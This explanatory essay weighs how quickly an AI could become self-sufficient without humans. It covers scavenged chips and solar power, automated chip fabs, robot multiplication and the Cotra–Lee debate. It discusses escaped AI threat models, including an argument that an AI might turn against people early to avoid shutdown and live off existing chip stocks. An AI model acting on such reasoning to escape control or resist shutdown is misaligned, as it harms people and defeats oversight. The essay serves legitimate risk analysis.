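Commenters on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) debated what such preparation would require. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses scenarios in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The commenters disagreed about how quickly such an AI could do without human industry, and they argued over a deliberately simple case.

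One side imagined that all humans died at once, leaving an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Each time the robots found another chip and panel, they could start another copy of the AI. They could also repair one another and build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades if someone keeps them cool and free of dust. Students had already built robots without fingers that could vacuum and cook, for about $20,000. This growing population would take a long time to make its own chips, but it would have as long as it needed.

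The main critic replied that robots and solar equipment depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic added that power generators would break too, leaving the AI without electricity in at most two weeks, and cited two Reddit discussions, one of them in a forum about surviving zombies. The critic thought that AI systems that had not already automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have few easily reached resources and very little computing power.

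The two-week limit did not apply in this case, because the other side had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. The critic had missed this, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. So the grid estimate holds up well for an AI that has not prepared, but it carries little weight for one with its own panels.

Running an AI on solar power takes more equipment than it seems to. A GPU drawing 700 watts around the clock uses about 17 kilowatt-hours a day. An ordinary rooftop panel in a sunny place produces about 2, so one GPU needs eight or nine panels, plus batteries for the night. A server with eight GPUs needs about 70 panels. A house or a small solar farm could supply that much power, and the AI could also run on a weaker chip, but the robots would first have to do a good deal of wiring. Many home solar systems shut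 down when the grid does, so somebody would also have to rewire them. The side defending the scenario thought a skilled engineer could do this with car batteries and other common parts.

All the other estimates depend on how much computing power the AI needs. If a single chip can run an AI as capable as a brilliant human, solar panels on a few rooftops could power a useful workforce. Today's strongest models need far more than one chip. If controlling a few robots took thousands of GPUs, the AI could run out of working computers before it had rebuilt anything.

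### How much would survive by luck?

One argument for scavenging is that many chips already exist. In a similar debate, a participant asked to imagine having 10,000 robots in an empty world doubted that they could easily survive for more than a few years or eventually make new GPUs. Someone replied that they could take any of the planet's chips, including millions still in their packaging, and that unused chips decay slowly enough for many to work decades later. This is plausible for chips kept dry, though nobody has run modern GPUs for long enough to check. Chips in flooded or burnt-out buildings would do worse.

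But working chips scattered around the world could keep an AI going only if at least one AI was running when the grid failed, with power and a robot able to fetch the next chip. These are unlikely to end up in the same place by accident, although that becomes easier to imagine as robots become common. An AI that planned ahead could prepare many such sites.

Having many sites would help a great deal if they failed independently. If each had a 5% chance of still working after ten years, the chance that at least one of 100 survived would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But identical robots tend to break in the same ways. If every site relied on the same joint and that joint wore out after three years, a thousand sites would be almost as likely to fail as one. More sites protect much better against local accidents, such as fires, than against a shared weakness in design.

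The robots are harder to assess than the chips. Neither side in these debates offered measurements of how long robots last without human maintenance. The number of robots would grow only if each one helped build more than one replacement about as good as itself before it wore out. One commenter suspected that robots made from salvaged car parts would lose precision with every generation and wear out the machines that built them, so the process would never get going. Repairing robots with factory-made spares would avoid some of these problems, but only until the spares ran out.

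A slow recovery would also face more disasters. According to Techno-Science, a popular science site, robots would depend on the same power plants and factories they maintained, so one event could disable everything at once. Its example is a solar storm as strong as the one that disrupted telegraph networks in 1859. It cites a 2017 study that put the chance of a comparable storm at between 3% and 10.3% per decade. Over 300 years, the low end of the critic's estimate, that gives a 60% to 96% chance of at least one. Such storms mainly threaten long power lines, however, so a few chips wired directly to nearby panels would be safer than a rebuilt grid.

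A well-prepared AI might be able to outlast humanity by scavenging, if it needed little computing power and had robots that could keep one another working. Scavenging would not let it escape from living people, who could easily raid or cut off a house with rooftop panels and a pair of robots.

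## Could an AI make new chips without people?

An AI with its own electricity supply would still depend on a stock of chips that shrinks every year. To replace them, it would have to take over a supply chain that runs from quartz mines to data centres. Software already controls some parts of that chain almost completely, but others still need people to do manual work.

### From quartz to a finished chip

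The supply chain begins with mines that produce very pure quartz. Other firms turn the quartz into silicon and slice it into wafers, the thin discs on which chip factories, or fabs, build circuits. Companies may have less reason to automate these early steps than to automate fabs. Clara Collier said in her interview with Cotra and Lee that a chipmaker has an obvious motive to train AI on its own specialised process, but that the motive is weaker for many of the thousands of components further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs eventually. Lee expects people to remain necessary for a long time, though he does not claim that robots could never replace them. Even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the other 1%.

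Inside the fab, lithography machines print patterns on the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which is produced by vaporising droplets of molten tin with a laser. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use this light. According to You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*, ASML builds them at a single site, and the technology took more than two decades and tens of billions of dollars to develop. An AI that took over working machines would not have to repeat that development, but it would need spare parts.

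Other machines grow, deposit and etch away thin layers of material. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, written by an engineer at a less advanced fab, follows a batch of 25 wafers through these steps. Software sends the batch to a free furnace, checks the furnace's settings and recent test results, and loads the right recipe. If a measurement looks wrong, a good system repeats it without human input. When one step leaves a layer slightly off target, the software can adjust the next step to compensate.

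People repair the machines when they break. In one of the article's sample maintenance records, an engineer takes apart a faulty wafer lift, finds a part that sticks at the end of its travel and replaces all three parts of that type while the machine is open. Engineers also design the experiments that improve the process. They change one condition for some of the wafers in a batch, then compare the electrical test results.

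The most advanced fabs need the same kind of help. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, has between 2,000 and 5,000 machines in each plant and relies on AI to manage them, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*. During the pandemic, only the equipment engineers had to be in the building. TSMC describes their job in a recruitment advert as maintaining the machines, diagnosing faults and fixing them. Another TSMC advert is for technicians to work on the automated system that carries wafers around the fab. The work involves climbing, heavy lifting and confined spaces, in twelve-hour shifts, and applicants need no experience. Fabs therefore need people for physical work, such as reaching a stuck conveyor, as well as for rare expertise.

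An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. After testing, the chip goes into a server, and the server goes into a data centre.

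Advanced chipmaking is concentrated in fewer places than most industries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity for advanced processors at about 90%. TrendForce (2026) reported that Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to have about 85% of production below 5 nanometres, the most advanced class, in 2030. An AI trying to rebuild the chip supply chain would need access to a handful of sites in particular countries and could not easily substitute others.

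### How long the steps take

A chip takes about half a year to make. Silicon Forward's *The 26-Week Journey* gives 16–18 weeks for the wafer and 8–10 weeks for packaging and testing. Silicon Forward is an anonymous website, but its packaging and testing figure fits Epoch AI's estimate of about ten weeks from finished processor wafer to sold chip.

Building a fab takes much longer. On an earnings call in April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. He was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan for his own chip factory (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*), so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedule supports his estimate. The company had already finished constructing its second Arizona fab by then but did not expect volume production there until the second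 half of 2027.

Packaging plants can expand faster than processor and memory fabs. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's capacity for the packaging that AI chips use rose almost fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If an AI had to rebuild everything, the processor and memory fabs would therefore limit how quickly it could do so. An AI that inherited working fabs wouldn't have to build them, but it would still have to learn to run them.

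An AI making chips only for itself might need just a small share of today's output. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones and personal computers took much of the rest. But a small fab needs nearly as many kinds of machine, chemical and spare part as a large one, so making fewer chips would reduce the number of different jobs by much less.

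### How close are fabs to running themselves?

Chipmakers rate automation on a scale that ends at level 5, full autonomy. A manager at SK hynix told The Elec, a trade publication, that most new fabs were at level 3 or 4, where many processes run without operators constantly watching them. SK hynix wants to reach level 5, and its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said in March 2026 that it aimed to have an autonomous fab by 2030 (*SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030*, The Korea Times, 2026).

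The plan has three parts: an AI that makes operating decisions, robots that do the physical work, and a "digital twin", a detailed simulation in which engineers can safely test changes (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*). The simulation is the furthest along. SK Telecom announced in June 2026 that it had built a digital twin of SK hynix's fabs, following similar work at Samsung and TSMC (Buntz, 2026, *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin*).

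Samsung (2026) has set the same year for turning all its factories, not only its chip fabs, into what it calls AI-driven ones. It is introducing humanoid and specialised robots to run production lines, move materials and assemble products. Its long-term investment plan, *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan*, also includes a fab for high-bandwidth memory and a production line for humanoid robots, so Samsung may soon make both the memory that AI runs on and robots that could help make it.

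Targets like these are better evidence of where the industry is heading than of when it will get there, and an "autonomous" fab can still have people in it. Software is taking over decisions faster than robots are taking over repairs. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, told an industry conference that fitting an O-ring into a machine or driving in a screw was still a significant challenge for robots. A human hand can move in 23 independent ways, more than most robot hands can. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, which covered the talk, also describes a maintenance robot that the equipment maker Lam Research has put into a working fab. Such robots make complicated repairs more precise, but they work under human direction and do not replace the staff. Warner expected humanoid robots to work alongside people for a time and gradually take on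 harder tasks.

Even if SK hynix meets its target and runs one memory fab with nobody inside, the fab would still need deliveries of wafers, gases and replacement parts from factories that people run. An AI that controlled only this fab could do much of the work of making memory chips without people until its supplies ran out, but it would still need people to make processors.

### What if everyone who knew how vanished?

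Lee thinks it quite possible that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that workers have it but have not written it down. Thousands of people in Taiwan handle very specific things, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid one particular problem.

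TSMC's fab in Arizona is a mild test of making chips with fewer experienced workers. It has the same machines and process recipes as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. But its finished wafers cost 30–50% more, and its yield, the share of good chips on each wafer, has been slow to rise, according to Vigilante's *In a knowledge economy, the supply chains that matter*. TSMC responded by temporarily moving hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan. Higher American wages may explain some of the extra cost, but not the slow improvement in yield.

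The Arizona plant supports Lee's premise more strongly than his conclusion. Machines and recipes were not enough, but a few hundred experienced workers seem to have brought much of what was missing, and the first fab began producing 4-nanometre chips in 2025. We can only guess how long the plant would have taken if there had been no experienced workers anywhere in the world. Lee's "decades" is also a guess, and he offered it as a possibility.

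*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives an even longer estimate, suggesting that AI could need more than a century, at current technology levels, to sustain itself completely without people. There is little reason to trust this number, because it rests on guesses by 2024 language models. Yamakawa listed 21 necessary technologies, such as self-repair and the acquisition of raw materials, and asked the models to rate how hard each would be on a five-level scale. The top level was defined in advance as problems that might take over a century.

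Cotra has two replies to Lee. First, she argues that AI systems will already have learned this tacit knowledge, because companies can make money by automating the work. Companies would train AI on fab tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Lee doubted that automating fabs would be very profitable. It would save thousands of workers' salaries, but he was not sure that human workers were limiting production. He assumed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining staff were there to fix machines, using knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Cotra answered that the profit would come more from building many new fabs than from speeding up one, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main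 obstacle was passing on the expertise.

Chipmakers' behaviour supports Cotra's view of the incentive to automate. Doh said that SK hynix wants autonomous fabs because demand is growing faster than anyone can build new fabs. Tim Archer, Lam Research's chief executive, presents maintenance robots as an answer to expected shortages of skilled workers. Samsung is linking its equipment and production data to more than 50,000 graphics chips, a project that NVIDIA says will help predict faults and improve manufacturing.

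An AI would also have a lot of fab records to learn from. *Semiconductor Fabs III* estimates that a fab with 1,000 machines, each reporting 250 signals once a second, records about 125 gigabytes an hour, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a year. Maintenance staff add written notes about what they found and replaced. So workers have written down more of their knowledge than the word "tacit" suggests, but a note that a part was sticking does not record how an experienced engineer knew to look there first.

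However, the AI that learned all this might not be the one that escaped. A model that escaped from another company's data centre would have to steal Samsung's records, or the AI trained on them, before Cotra's first reply applied to it.

Her second reply is that a sufficiently general AI could learn the job without earlier training, by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error. If it learned much more efficiently from each attempt than people do, an unfamiliar task would slow it down but not stop it.

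Trial and error is slow in chipmaking. If a wafer spends about 17 weeks in the fab, an AI that waited for each batch before starting the next would complete only three rounds of experiments a year. It could learn faster by running many experiments in parallel and measuring wafers during production, as human engineers do. But TSMC, which has the best experts and already does this, still needs a year or two to bring a new fab up to speed. An AI restarting abandoned fabs would probably need at least that long, even with capable robots. Decades seems too long an estimate if it also had the fabs' records.

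### Would the AI need new chips soon?

While people still run the fabs, an escaped AI could buy new chips or rent time on them, as other customers do, but many customers would be ahead of it. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. SK hynix's chief executive expects it to last until the end of 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026).

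Cotra points out that an AI population could grow at first without new hardware, so it could do this even if people stopped supplying chips or were no longer there. The AI could fit more copies on the same chips by making its code more efficient or by distilling itself, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

Suppose that a fraction *w* of the chips fails each year and that the number of copies each chip can run multiplies by *g* each year. Starting from *C*₀ copies, the number running after *t* years is

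*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × [(1 − *w*) × *g*]^*t*.

If *w* = 0.09, the higher of the two annual failure rates for AI chips discussed earlier, and *g* = 3, chosen for illustration, the population grows by a factor of 0.91 × 3 = 2.73 a year.

| Years without new chips | Chips still working | Copies each chip can run | Total copies, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 91% | 3 | 2.7 |
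| 2 | 83% | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 27 | 20 |
| 5 | 62% | 243 | 152 |

A much slower efficiency gain of 10% a year would make up for the failures and keep the number of copies steady, because 0.91 × 1.10 is about 1.

The last row of the table is not a forecast, because an AI cannot go on tripling its efficiency for ever. Cotra expects a growing population to run out of pure software improvements and need more hardware. Gains might also slow well before any hard limit if the AI could not run large experiments. Developers find better methods by training models and comparing them, and they have to test at full size because a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one. An AI short of chips would have to run fewer copies of itself to make room for these experiments. Using half its chips for research would halve the population at once. At the rate in the table, the AI would recover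 the loss in about eight months, but at a gain of 10% a year it would never recover it unless the experiments sped progress up again. The AI would also lose the help of human researchers, whose published methods it could otherwise copy.

The smaller model produced by distillation also usually loses some ability. If it can no longer plan a repair, a thousand copies of it are less useful than ten copies of a model that can.

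Even a limited improvement in efficiency would offset chip failures for years, though. If the AI made itself ten times more efficient and never improved again, failures at 9% a year would take about 24 years to bring it back to its original number of copies (ln 10 / −ln 0.91). That assumes it can use every surviving chip. If one dead chip disabled a whole eight-chip server, the same tenfold gain would last only about three years. Being able to move working chips between servers, or link them over the network, would therefore give this AI more time than another tenfold gain in efficiency.

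An escaped AI might also find unused chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 AI chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for sale to China.

These margins support an argument that an AI could turn against people before it can make chips, as long as it is confident that it will be able to make them later. Waiting is risky because people might shut the AI down or build a rival with different goals. It could instead act early and rely on existing stocks of chips, fuel and materials, most of which humans would no longer be using. On this view, even power stations could run for a while without new fuel, because data centres would be almost their only remaining customers.

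The argument is much stronger for chips than for electricity. An unattended grid would probably fail within about a day, while chips fail slowly enough to allow time for several failed attempts at restarting a fab.

The AI would have reason to doubt that it could run a fab, because AI Impacts' objection about untested skills applies especially strongly there. Having years of spare chips would reduce the risk, though not remove it, by giving the AI time to make mistakes and correct them. This would require the AI to start with enough working robots to replace the O-rings, and to be able to repair or replace those robots before they wear out.

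## How fast could robots replace the workers an AI needs?

Even with spare chips, an AI would need something with hands to install them, free stuck conveyors and repair power lines. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of robots to take over their work. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) puts the number of humanoid robots in the world in 2025 at about 10,000. Reaching 10 million would be a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time and on when robots become good enough to do the work.

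### How long would robots take to double?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast robots could multiply once robots and factories can build more of themselves without human workers. The paper is a rough note published by the research group Forethought, and they warn that they are not very confident in its methods. Using two approaches, they expect that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

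One route starts from the factories that already exist. If factories worth *K* produce *Y* worth of goods a year, and all those goods are machines and buildings for more factories, they need *K*/*Y* years to produce their own value. For American manufacturing, the figures are about $5.4 trillion of capital and $2.6 trillion of output a year:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The doubling time would fall to about 1.4 years (ln 2 × 2.1) if each new machine started work immediately and helped to make the next ones. But the capital figure leaves out the factory workers, and robots would have to replace them too.

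The note gives both American figures in billions, which must be a mistake, since $2.6 billion a year would be about $8 of manufacturing per American. That mistake doesn't affect the ratio, but the summary table also has the division upside down, which would change the result. Dividing output by capital gives a growth rate, about 0.48 a year, so finding a length of time requires dividing capital by output.

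The other route asks how long a robot would take to earn its own price. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year:

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months.

The table inverts this division too, which would give 2.4, the number of robots that one robot could pay for in a year.

The assumed $240,000 comes to about $27 an hour if the robot works every hour of the year. Davidson and Hadshar put the pay of American labourers at $13–26 an hour, so the five-month figure holds only if the robot is as useful as a well-paid labourer and hardly ever stops.

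Five months is also too short because somebody has to build the factories that make the new robots, and Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to allow for this. A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Let *T* be the payback time and *d* the delay between paying for a new robot and its first day of work, both in years. If the robots put everything they earn into more robots, their number grows at a steady rate *g* that satisfies

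*g* e^(*gd*) = 1/*T*,

and it doubles every ln 2 / *g* years.

| Cost of a robot and its share of a factory | Value of its work per year | Delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $240,000 | None | 3.5 months |
| $100,000 | $240,000 | 1 year | 9 months |
| $200,000 | $240,000 | 1 year | 13 months |
| $200,000 | $57,000 | 1 year | 3 years |

The last row describes a robot that does $13-an-hour work for half the hours in the year. Davidson and Hadshar's own estimates of the doubling time vary by a similar amount, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" in the appendix. Both are much faster than the last doubling of the world's stock of robots, mostly factory machines, which took six years.

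They lean towards the shorter end of their range because people would help build the robots, companies could convert existing factories, and manufacturers have managed to double the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars about every two years. An escaped AI would have human help and existing factories only while people kept cooperating, either because they did not know about the AI or because they wanted the robots for themselves. If people were trying to starve it of resources, the time needed would probably be closer to the longer figure.

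The AI would also have uses for its robots besides building more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of automated factories that could double in two years if they made nothing but more factories. If only 75% of them do that, the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and takes about 2.5 years to double. Using robots to guard data centres or repair the grid would slow growth in the same way.

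### Why doubling might speed up

Products usually become cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which gives the fall in cost for each doubling of total production. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses a fall of 20% per doubling, the figure for solar energy, and cites estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries. At 20%, a thousandfold increase in total production, or about ten doublings, would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

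Cheaper robots would also multiply faster. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same robots can make twice as many in a year, so the doubling time halves. If costs fall 20% per doubling, they halve after about three doublings (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). Davidson and Hadshar also estimate three doublings from data on the American economy as a whole. They found one to ten doublings in the chemical industry and one to 2.5 in hardware. Computer chips are an exception, with costs halving after only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate of robots would probably double after one to five doublings of their number.

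Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Then going from 10,000 to 10 million robots takes

(3 × 1) + (3 × ½) + (3 × ¼) + (1 × ⅛) ≈ 5.4 years,

compared with ten years if the doubling time never changes. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| First doubling takes | Doubling time never changes | Halves every 5 doublings | Halves every 3 doublings | Halves every doubling |
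|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10.8 years | 4 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 22.5 years | 16.1 years | 6 years |

The early doublings take most of the time. In the 5.4-year case, the robots need three years to grow from 10,000 to 80,000 and only 2.4 more to reach 10 million. Starting with more robots would skip the slowest part of this growth. Needing 100 million robots instead of 10 million would add only about four months.

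Learning curves are less reliable for a whole industrial system than for one product. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if factories, power lines or some type of machine got cheaper more slowly than robots, that item would hold back everything else. Chip factories are an obvious candidate, because every robot needs chips and new chip factories are slow to build.

### How many robots do factories make now?

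In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling their output every six months since 2022. If that continued, they would make about 64,000 in 2026. These doublings are faster than the first ones in the example above, but people are building these robots in ordinary factories, so this growth is not evidence of how fast robots could build more robots.

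Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably unrepresentative. Doubling is easy when a whole industry makes only a few thousand units, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. In the payback calculation, such a robot earns almost nothing and never pays for itself. Output of robot arms, which do useful work in car and electronics factories, reached about 570,000 in 2025 but takes around eight years to double.

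Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow if humanoids became useful and demand jumped hugely at the end of 2027, with human engineers and workers still doing the building. They think the world could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5–10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Factories take six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, so construction would take up much of the first year.

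Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take factories with about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Denain and Rivière think 40,000 people could build these factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. If robots could do those jobs, about 1% of a year's output would be enough to staff the factories.

Parts are a bigger problem than assembly. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. One of the main types is the planetary reducer. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and Denain and Rivière's humanoid design needs six, so the entire output would be enough for 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, or to grow 10–30-fold if demand jumps.

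Other forecasts are much faster. Todd estimates in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a summary of his argument, that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that reaching that rate would take about one year with a superintelligent AI in charge. A billion humanoids would weigh roughly as much as a year's output of cars, so the tonnage alone doesn't rule this out. But Todd gives only order-of-magnitude estimates, whereas Denain and Rivière counted the parts. Their forecast is the better guide to what people could do in three years, though they deliberately leave out superintelligent planning and robots that build robots.

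### Could robots make all their own parts?

Robots can multiply without outside help only if they can make all their own parts. In 1980 a NASA summer study sketched a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil but would still need Earth to supply the parts it could not make.

A growing robot population would need more and more imported parts. If robots could make 95% of each new robot, 10 million new robots would still need outside parts equivalent to 500,000 complete robots. The last few per cent would probably be the hardest parts to make, such as chips and precision gears. An AI could stockpile these parts before it lost its human suppliers, but the more robots it planned to build, the more parts it would have to stockpile.

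Clark describes a more recent proposal for lunar industry that starts with a system that cannot fully copy itself and improves it over six generations of manufacturing, from gases, water and crude alloys up to large-scale production. The first robots would make machines like those of the 1700s, then progressively more modern ones. The whole process is estimated to take a few decades. An AI on Earth with access to working factories could skip most of those steps, which is why the estimates in this section are so much shorter. An AI that had lost those factories would have to rebuild industry in a way more like the lunar plan.

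### Lee's case that robots will take much longer

Lee thinks people overestimate how close humanoids are to replacing workers. He and Cotra agreed that robots with arms and legs already exist, but his first objection is that these robots are nowhere near humans at handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics. Picking up something fragile is much harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force, which a human hand does with the help of a huge number of touch sensors.

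Their interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot need not copy human senses. Driverless cars make up for not having human eyes by adding laser and radar sensors to their cameras, and a robot hand might make up for a poor sense of touch in a similar way.

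Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful without new hardware. She admits that roboticists disagree about this. Denain and Rivière partly support her view, noting that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. They also warn that good hands could be expensive to make. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, in each hand, and if most makers followed Tesla, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

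Lee concedes that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. But an AI that had to keep everything running would also need the jobs those robots couldn't do, such as work with the O-rings and screws that Samsung's engineer described.

#### Breakdowns

Lee's stronger objection is about reliability. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not pay for itself.

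Zaccone and colleagues provide a way to work out how much this matters. In their model, each working robot helps to make new ones at a rate *r*, and robots wear out at a rate *δ*, so in the simplest case their number changes at

d*A*/d*t* = (*r* − *δ*)*A*.

If *r*/*δ* is below 1, the population shrinks however many robots there are.

A robot population that would double every year if nothing wore out has *r* ≈ 0.69. It would take 1.4 years to double if the robots lasted five years on average (*δ* = 0.2), 1.9 years if they lasted three, and 3.6 years if they lasted two. If they lasted less than about 17 months on average, the population would shrink. Repairs, such as replacing an elbow motor, would lengthen the average life. But a robot that spent half its time waiting for repair would do half as much work, which would halve *r*.

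The model also allows robots to become more productive as their numbers grow, for example because they can specialise. A small population could then shrink while a larger one grew. People might build enough robots for ordinary commercial reasons to pass the threshold between the two, and an AI would only have to wait. Nobody can yet say where that threshold lies, because no robots make robots without people and there are no data from which to estimate these rates.

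Lee thinks reliability would matter less on a small scale. An AI that needed only a thousand robots could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep replacing them, but he doubts that a thousand would be anywhere near enough.

#### Sidewalk robots and driverless cars

Lee's pessimism comes from years of reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that move at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He is not sure why, but suspects a mixture of thin profits, repairs and the human labour needed to look after them.

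Progress on driverless cars was hard to predict for a different reason. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo now has a working system, but Lee expects it to take years more to replace most taxis, because it has to build cars and win regulators' approval.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that robots had good enough bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but he did not accept that engineers can predict when a robot will become durable and easy to repair.

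She also expects AI companies to automate their supply chain faster than taxi firms or lunch services adopted robots. She argues in her Planned Obsolescence post on self-sufficient AI that the AI industry is lightly regulated, likes new technology and could buy up suppliers that moved too slowly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use by more than a couple of years once the AI was capable enough. This fairly answers the Starship example, where weak profits probably did much to slow adoption. It is less convincing about Waymo, which had rich backers and strong reasons to hurry but still took a decade to handle the last 1% of cases.

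Wartime production suggests that factories can increase output much faster than in either of Lee's examples when demand is strong enough. Denain and Rivière report that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months, up from 1.25-fold a year. But the planes already worked, while synthetic rubber, which the United States hardly made before the war, took four years to become an industry despite enormous government spending.

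Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Going from 10,000 to 100 million takes about 13 doublings, so his range implies a doubling time of roughly 9 to 18 months, close to Davidson and Hadshar's. Lee therefore largely agrees with the optimists about how fast good robots would multiply, but disagrees about when they will exist and whether the last 1% of tasks will then still need a human.

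### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and in January 2026 she forecast that it would more likely than not exist by early 2036. In her debate with Lee, she explained that this forecast assumes AI's general intelligence will improve greatly and that factories and mines will be automated at the same time as software. She also thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, by inventing tiny self-replicating machines.

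Lee puts the chance that robots could replace these workers within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He allows 10 to 20 years for scaling up, which leaves 30 to 40 years of that median mainly for inventing a good enough robot and automating the last human jobs.

Lee and Cotra largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee will watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks specialised machines will do most of the work, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix faults. If robotics advanced quickly without many humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people will stay essential. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress too. She wants researchers to map the whole AI production stack, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it could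 lose without affecting the AI. If robot skills stagnated over the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages of doing without humans. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something, however little, with no people involved. Farming has not reached this point. Tractors make farmers vastly more productive, but if nobody could work on a farm, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero.

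At *parity*, removing the AI would slow an industry more than removing all the people would, though people might still be much better at some important tasks. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, since the best a human partner can do is agree with the program's moves.

Cotra applies these stages to AI research and AI production, meaning the whole industrial system that makes and runs AI. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research and expects it to get there within a couple of years. Parity could take a couple more years, and supremacy perhaps another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so she expects progress in production to depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

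Adequacy in AI production is a slightly weaker condition than self-sufficiency. A robot-run industry that made one chip for every ten that wore out would be producing chips without people, but it would eventually run out of them. To last, it must at least replace what it loses, just as it must build robots faster than they break.

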